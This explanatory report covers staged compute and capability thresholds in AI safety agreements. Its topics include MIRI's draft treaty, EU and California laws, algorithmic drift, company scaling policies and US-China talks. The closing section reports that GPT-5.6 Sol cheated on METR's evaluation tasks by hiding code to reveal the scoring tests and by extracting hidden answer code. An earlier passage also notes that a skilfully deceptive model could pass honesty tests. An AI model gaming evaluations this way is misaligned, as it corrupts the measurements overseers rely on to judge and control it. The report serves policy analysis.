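# Staged numerical thresholds in AI safety agreements and the risk of compliance gaps

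## What is a staged threshold, and what is a compliance gap?

A staged threshold is a limit that takes effect in steps. A treaty, law or company policy sets a number or a level of capability that applies now and a stricter or fuller standard that applies later. Arms-control and environmental treaties have used this method for decades, and people who write rules for advanced AI have borrowed it. An early step might forbid training a model with more than a certain amount of computation, and the last step might require good evidence that a model is safe before it is released.

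A *staged agreement* is any instrument whose obligations take effect or tighten in this way, whether governments negotiated it or a company wrote it alone. An *interim target* is a limit that a party must meet, or a task it must complete, before the last stage. The *final standard* is the limit, safeguard or condition that the stages should lead to. A party can meet every interim target even though nobody has worked out how to meet the final standard, or even how to check whether it has been met. A *compliance gap* is the difference between meeting a target as worded and achieving, or being able to achieve, what the target stands for.

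### Why agree in steps

Distrust is one reason to stage an agreement, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will keep a full agreement. The government gains 10 units of security if both sides keep it and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Signing everything at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the government stays out. Suppose instead that the two sides begin with a tenth of the commitment. If the rival cheats at this stage, the government detects this and leaves, having lost only 2 units. A rival that complies goes on to keep the rest. The expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, so signing makes sense.

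That improvement depends on behaviour in the early step predicting behaviour later. If the early step is so easy that a rival who will later cheat or be unable to comply still meets it, the government gains 1 at the start and loses 18 afterwards. The expected payoff from signing becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 17 = −0.8, so the government should again expect to lose by signing.

Another reason to go slowly is that much of what is needed to verify AI commitments does not exist yet. *Verification* means that others gather evidence that a party is keeping its commitment, which takes instruments, access and trained people. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the leading AI companies in the United States and China do not currently supply the information that even an incident hotline between the two governments would need. A first stage can cover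 something inspectors can already count while others develop ways to check the rest.

The right final number is also often unknown. Nobody can say with confidence at what amount of computing a model becomes dangerous, or what test score proves it harmless. A provisional figure lets the parties act in the meantime, but they may not learn anything more, and if nobody revisits the figure, it becomes permanent in practice.

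### Kinds of threshold

A *cap* is a level that nobody may exceed. A *trigger* is a level at which a developer takes on new duties, and the developer may go further if it performs them. Draft treaties that forbid training runs above a stated size contain caps. The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains a trigger. Once the computing used to train a general-purpose model passes a stated amount, the law presumes that the model poses a wider risk, and its developer must assess that risk and report serious incidents. The difference matters most for a party just below the line, which is already complying with a rule if the line is a cap, but has no extra duty yet if it is a trigger and may not have prepared for one.

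Both examples count an input. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used to train a model is its *training compute*. Training compute is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what matters, which is what the model can do. A *capability threshold* is based on what the model can do. For example, a company might promise to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) more tightly against theft once tests show that the model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Capabilities are more closely connected with harm than compute is, but compute is fairly easy to count, while the result of a capability test depends on who runs it and how hard they try to draw the capability out.

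Stages can also start by date or by event. The AI Act mostly uses dates. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used events in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards when a model reached the next level of capability. Either kind of stage can start before anyone is ready for it, but an event can also come sooner than planned, and it can pass unnoticed if nobody is testing for it.

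### Four ways a final standard can lack support

An *unsupported standard* is a final standard that lacks a definition, a way to measure it, the technical means to meet it, or a body to enforce it. Lacking any one of these is enough to leave a party without a workable final standard.

The simplest case is a missing definition. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Stephen Wu, an investor whose comments appear in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an "incident", and whether a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash would count. Without a shared definition, two governments could both keep a promise to report every incident while reporting entirely different things.

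A standard can be clearly defined and still lack a way to measure compliance. For example, lawyers could define deception reasonably well for a rule that a model must not deceive its overseers. But a model that deceives skilfully would also look honest in many tests, so passing them would be weak evidence of compliance, and two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

The technical means are missing when everyone knows what the standard requires and how to check it, but no one can meet it. Suppose an agreement requires developers to protect their model weights against theft by a determined foreign intelligence service. Auditors could test this by staging attacks. If every developer fails, the remaining problem is one of engineering, and redrafting the agreement won't solve it.

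The fourth gap is the lack of an enforcer. Lee and Hedlin write that enforcement is thin in the United States, where no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills that would require such reports have stalled. The administration's "Superintelligence Force" is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The main federal testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China's government does have wide powers over technology companies, but it has spread them across the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission and others, with no specialised central body for AI safety. An international standard would have to rely on these national arrangements, at least at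 first.

The distinction is useful because each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Negotiators can write a definition quickly if they are willing. Developing a measure takes research, building the technical means takes engineering that may not succeed by a given date, and setting up an enforcer takes money and political consent. Some gaps must also be closed in order, because nobody can measure something that hasn't been defined, and an enforcer without a measure can rely only on its own opinion.

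### A small invented agreement

In a hypothetical pact between two countries, Northland and Southland, Article 1 takes effect at once and forbids developers in either country from training a model with more than a stated amount of compute, X. After three years, Article 2 replaces it and allows a developer to exceed X only if the new model "will remain under reliable human control".

For three years Southland follows the rules. Its largest training run uses 0.8X, it files its reports on time, and Northland's inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and find nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Southland's developers do no work on controlling larger models. Neither government has defined "reliable" or devised a test for it, and the pact doesn't specify who would judge the result. When the fourth year begins, Southland has no way to satisfy Article 2, despite its clean record, because all four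 kinds of support are missing.

The outcome then depends on the clause that sets when the cap ends, which the negotiators may have thought minor. If the cap expires on schedule, developers can train models of any size under a condition that nobody can apply. If it stays until someone satisfies Article 2, it becomes an indefinite ban that neither government meant to sign, and they will be more tempted each year to leave the agreement. Alternatively, the two governments may declare an existing test good enough, which would lower the final standard to whatever their developers can already pass.

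Southland has not cheated. But if Northland had spent the same three years building tests and safeguards, its compliance reports would look just like Southland's, because Article 1 covers only the size of training runs. Southland's clean record is therefore not a sign that it is getting closer to Article 2. The cap may still have been good policy, since three years without larger models may have been worth having.

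A *readiness milestone* is an interim target that tests whether the means of meeting the final standard exist and work. Such a milestone would have shown the difference between the two countries. The pact could have required both governments to agree on a test of human control by the end of the first year, and to run it on a model well below X by the end of the second. Southland would then have failed in year two, with a year left to address the problem.

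### Which instruments exist

Four kinds of instrument contain, or could contain, staged limits on AI, and they differ considerably in how binding they are. Of those in the table, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence needs an introduction. Large American technology companies signed it with the administration in September 2026.

| Instrument | Example | Does it bind? | Does it contain numbers? |
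|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Only the company, which can rewrite it | Few; mostly capability levels in words |
| Statute | The EU's AI Act | Yes, with penalties | Yes: amounts of training compute, and dates |
| Voluntary accord | The White House accord | No | No deadline for reporting incidents, according to Lee and Hedlin |
| Proposed treaty | Researchers' drafts of an international cap | Not until states ratify one | Often, including caps on training compute |

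The instruments that set the most exact numerical limits on AI development worldwide are thus not binding on anyone. As of late November 2026, no international agreement with staged numerical limits on AI appears to be in force. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between Washington and Beijing to take a long time.

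### The American and Chinese talks

The nearest thing to a beginning is the dialogue between the United States and China. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement, on 24 September, that the two sides had held a first exchange on AI during their eighth round of economic consultations, alongside talks on tariffs and investment. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late on 25 September, the White House published a list of outcomes. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the list included the incident channel and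 a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet again by November. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Some people close to the talks knew that these details had to be settled. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, spoke to people involved on the Chinese side and set out an agenda for November. The two governments would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk" and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would also settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. A later numerical limit would need much the same definitions and rules to support it. American aims were less specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent,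 who leads the talks for Washington, wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and establish the warning channel, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported before he left for China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. No written statement after the meeting included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed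 to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also still had to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, according to the same article.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two largest AI powers have announced a general aim, but have not yet published a definition, a measure or a first numerical threshold.

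The follow-up round of the dialogue was due before the end of the month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th and again placed the preparations within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No report has emerged that the round took place or decided anything.

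## How are limits on training compute chosen?

Negotiators who want a limit in force before a dangerous model exists cannot easily base it on capability, because developers have to train and test a model to find out what it can do. But developers can estimate a run's training compute in FLOP before it begins, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned length of the run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. It has drafted a treaty for that purpose and explains how it chose the compute limits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI's main reason for limiting compute, measured in FLOP, is that outsiders can check it, because large training runs need thousands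 of specialised chips that inspectors can find and monitor. Compute also tracks what a run costs, and more of it has generally meant a more capable model.

Compute is only loosely linked to capability, however. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. The difference comes from better data and training methods, which a count of operations does not measure. The comparison appears in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI.

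Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its training compute. Loss is roughly a measure of how badly the model guesses the next word in text it has not seen. No accepted formula converts loss into an ability to design a pathogen or carry out AI research. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

Errors in using compute as a proxy for risk matter more when a threshold is a cap than when it is a filter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer inspection. A filter can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because further tests follow. A cap has no such second step, so the rule keeps any error in the proxy.

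### How MIRI arrived at its numbers

The treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval, and inspectors may monitor them and order a pause. Smaller runs need no permission. Existing models of any size may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) must be in a monitored facility. These limits apply under the full agreement, which MIRI would reach through milder steps.

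MIRI based its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on existing models, not on a calculation of where danger begins. It writes that "nobody knows" how high would be too high. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, and MIRI does not consider such models dangerous in the relevant sense. Experience with these models therefore gives some support for a cap slightly below them. MIRI acknowledges that it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins.

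Under that much uncertainty, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. A cap that is too low would deprive the world of useful AI, while one that is too high might let someone build a system that nobody can contain, which MIRI thinks could lead to human extinction. AI companies have also begun to say that they cannot rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, so the present frontier may be close to serious danger. Someone who accepts the same facts about compute but thinks superintelligence is remote, or that governments could contain it, would choose a much higher cap.

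The reasons for the other limits are more practical. Models at the 10²² scale have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to pass that level by accident. The 10²³ limit on further training exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall those weights, but they could still forbid large modifications to the models.

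The limit of 16 chips has to fit the limits on training. In FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer gets half of that in practice, which they call realistic but optimistic. The sum is then:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 730 days

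The same chips reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so an unmonitored cluster could easily carry out a run that its owner should have declared. It would need two years to reach the prohibited level, and inspectors might notice the cluster in that time.

The calculation is sound for one cluster, but ten clusters of 16 chips that shared the work without loss would need only 73 days. The treaty forbids owners to network small clusters this way, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists improvements in distributed training among the developments that could make compute limits fail. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips. If MIRI had put ease of inspection first, it would have set higher limits, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips.

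A commenter on MIRI's post thought that enforceability should have counted for more in choosing the limit. They suggested that superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in little more than a day. Inspectors could not enforce a limit that low, the commenter argued, so a sensible plan should not depend on it. MIRI's plan addresses very efficient methods by restricting the research that would discover them, though research is harder to inspect than chips.

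### What other proposals and laws use

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that four set numerical limits. The four are MIRI's treaty, *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). Three of them also limit computing speed, in FLOP per second, because speed determines how soon a developer could reach a prohibited amount of training compute.

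| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licence, approval or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limits on speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None stated | None stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁷, prohibited above 10¹⁹ |
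| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁸, prohibited above 10²⁰ |

The strictest prohibition has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. Earlier proposals were even further apart. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP, in a 2023 paper by Miotti and Wasil, to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti's later proposal begins to regulate only at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the threshold in the earlier paper, though nobody measured a change of that size in the level of compute at which danger begins.

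Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti's group, both prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but they set different speed limits. A facility running at Aguirre's maximum speed would reach that total in about 116 days, while one running at the maximum in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years. If a government broke the agreement, its rivals would have far longer to respond under the slower limit.

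The thresholds already in law trigger obligations for developers but do not prohibit any run because of its size. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, sets its threshold for a frontier model at a total of 10²⁶. Above California's threshold, a developer must publish its safety practices and report incidents. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break MIRI's treaty but fall below both legal thresholds. Another reader of MIRI's post, who compared it with the two laws, suspected that lawmakers chose their numbers for political feasibility, with little safety analysis.

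### How a fixed number drifts

As training methods improve, a fixed compute limit in a treaty permits increasingly capable models, even if everyone complies. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, then in two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

Estimates of the yearly fall vary widely, and because the fall compounds, the differences soon become very large. The table shows the effect of three of the rates in current use. Its last column extends MIRI's own check to future years, giving the time 16 H100s would then need to match what a 10²⁴ FLOP training run achieves today.

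| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP will be worth in two years, in today's terms | Cap needed in two years to keep capability level | Time for 16 H100s in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

MIRI set its cap at 10²⁴, slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after it wrote. Even at the slowest of the rates above, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, a run at the cap would overtake both models within about 18 months, so the safety margin could be gone before the treaty took effect. At a sixteenfold yearly fall, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ run in two years with one below 10²², which would need no approval.

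The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates its result as a halving every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3). That is about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round up to three. The study covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and its data predate the recent wave of reasoning models.

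Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's survey attributes the sixfold figure to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and gives its range across families of models as twofold to fiftyfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range, two- to sixfold, but relies on a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025, found a median of sixteenfold. The sixtyfold in its title is a weighted average of the same data, and its author expected twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

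These intervals are wide because the estimates often rest on only a handful of models. To get a figure like MIRI's, a researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with record-low compute, and fits a line through them. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would be an improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, over a year. That rate is implausible, but less obvious flukes of the same kind can remain in the averages. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, so some of the measured progress may not carry over to real work. The best guess in Epoch AI's analysis is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At those rates, a model trained two years after a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP was set could stay within it and still match one that would have needed between 4 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 ×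 10²⁷ FLOP at the start.

There is also reason to think drift would be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes in method whose benefits grow with the size of the run. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of past progress worked like this, part of it came from making runs bigger, which a cap would prevent. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Epoch AI's author also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, which a cap on compute would not limit.

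MIRI's treaty is meant to slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. It would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable and restrict training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because otherwise the clusters inspectors must find would get smaller every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. An average rate also obscures sudden jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, which equals roughly two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. Barnett likewise thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

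These restrictions don't cover progress made before the treaty takes effect, which is when MIRI expects its margin to shrink. Nobody checks the techniques used in training runs below 10²² FLOP either, so MIRI is also betting that secret improvements would not be enough to build a superintelligence at that scale. Without a ban on research, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to look for smaller facilities each time.

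### What goes into the total

Two governments can agree on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and still disagree about whether a particular model exceeds it. They have to agree on how to count operations, because a chip works faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and a developer might claim that an 8-bit operation should count as half. MIRI's text uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to a shorter format.

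Post-training, in which developers train a model further after pre-training to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools, is a larger problem. Scholefield and colleagues report a dispute over whether a threshold should include it. Leaving it out would be a serious omission because, by one estimate in Epoch AI's survey, a typical post-training innovation improves a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the original training compute would. A model trained at MIRI's cap could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's definition of a training run covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as pre-training.

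MIRI's articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs. A developer could put an old model through eleven more runs of just under 10²² FLOP each. The total would exceed the 10²³ limit on post-training, but no single run would be large enough to declare. An annex could add such a rule in one sentence, and MIRI leaves much of the detail to annexes.

A limit on training compute does not cover inference, the running of a finished model. Reasoning models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, and the extra computing does not count toward the training total. Barnett warns that if longer running can make a model dangerous, governments may have to monitor inference as well, which is a much bigger task because a model that needs 10,000 or more chips for training can run on a few. But he adds that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of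 inference, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors may already be watching those.

Distillation also leaves compute out of the count. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and usually reports only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The effect on a limit depends on whether developers may still train new large models. MIRI's treaty stops them from doing so, and since distillation gives a small model no obvious way to surpass its teacher, the best existing models set a rough ceiling. Under a trigger there is no such ceiling, because a company can train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, accept the duties that come with it, and distil much of its ability into a model below the threshold.

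Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a published model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 300 times what MIRI would allow for the same work. A proportion is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible for a model, since someone who made a small change should not have to document the whole model. It is a much weaker measure of danger, because post-training can greatly improve a model with far less than a third of the original compute.

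## How are capability thresholds set and measured?

Capability limits require more judgement than compute limits, because someone has to test the finished model and interpret the results.

### From a feared harm to a decision

A company first writes a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. In a common example, someone with a science degree and no experience of weapons uses a model to make a known pathogen. The company then works out what the model would need to be able to do for the plan to succeed, and this becomes the threshold. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines its thresholds as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. The definition appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a non-profit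 organisation that tests AI models.

Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use safer tasks that resemble parts of the work. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with long virology tasks, knowledge questions and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. A high score on virology questions does not prove that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help, and a low score may only mean that the testers chose the wrong questions. Someone therefore has to judge from all the results whether the model has crossed the threshold.

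### How the companies word their levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two capability levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

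The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. The policy also has a threshold for AI that automates research. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Their wording below comes from the version METR surveyed in December 2025.

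| Level | What the model can do | Numbers in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Only the baseline year |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new one without human intervention | None |
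| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop and use a new weapon | A team with "millions of dollars"; "hundreds" of specialists; a 2023 baseline |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Costs within a factor of 5; a twofold pace |
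| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

Most of these levels depend on how someone interprets words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe". The figures in CB-2 describe the attacker and the scarcity of the expertise, not a test score that a model has to reach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter. It requires signatories' risk tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

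A fixed baseline of 2021 counts all the help that AI models have added since then. If OpenAI instead measured each new model against the best tools already on the market, each might add too little help to cross the threshold, even if together they had made weapons much easier to build.

Anthropic's twofold test is the most numerical of these thresholds, but it still leaves room for dispute. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, an effective increase of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic must compare the new pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused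 a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration. In July Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady overall but much faster than it would have been without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 measuring growth in the company's capability index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. But it warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha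 puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. A slow baseline would make the later growth look faster. Anthropic's earlier estimate of the speedup, which left out several unreleased models, was 1.7 times.

The interval therefore includes 2, and the choice of models and baseline can move the estimate above or below it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised the company's own assessment within weeks.

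### Ruling a capability out

A model that completes a dangerous task in testing has the capability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. A developer that waits for proof of danger may therefore not get it until after release.

Anthropic changed its policy in 2024 to account for this, replacing a fixed list of tests with a requirement for a positive argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. When it could not make that argument for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI followed the same logic in August 2026, when it concluded from test results and expert opinion that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

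A company can have good reason to apply safeguards even when it only suspects that its model is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost 1 unit and releasing a dangerous model without them costs 50. Safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. A company that is 95% sure its model is harmless should still apply them, because the remaining 5% chance of danger is higher than 2%.

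The calculation changes if the threshold is a cap, because the developer may have to abandon the model. If that means a loss of 20 units, the developer breaks even only at a 40% chance of danger. Companies have accepted "cannot rule out" as a reason to add safeguards, but they would probably resist it as a reason to abandon a model. An agreement with a capability cap has to state how sure the parties must be and which side has to prove its case.

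Ruling capabilities out has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had reached the research threshold it then used required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In June it decided that its model Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

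A developer can sometimes avoid the question by comparing models. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the research threshold because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. That is reasonable if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the tests cover the abilities that matter. But a mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to every model the company compares with it.

### A 16-hour cap, applied to one model

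A time horizon expresses capability as one number, which makes it attractive for a treaty. METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a day. It records how often the model succeeds at each and fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the model runs for 16 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained.

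Suppose an agreement forbids developers to release any model with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours, and OpenAI wants to release GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how the evaluators score these attempts.

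| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Under a 16-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Complies |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Breaches |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Breaches |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so under its usual method OpenAI could release the model. This is reasonable because the model did not do the work, but it can make the horizon too short, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding and exploiting a hidden flaw is itself a capability that the parties to a safety agreement might want to limit. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model,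 which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

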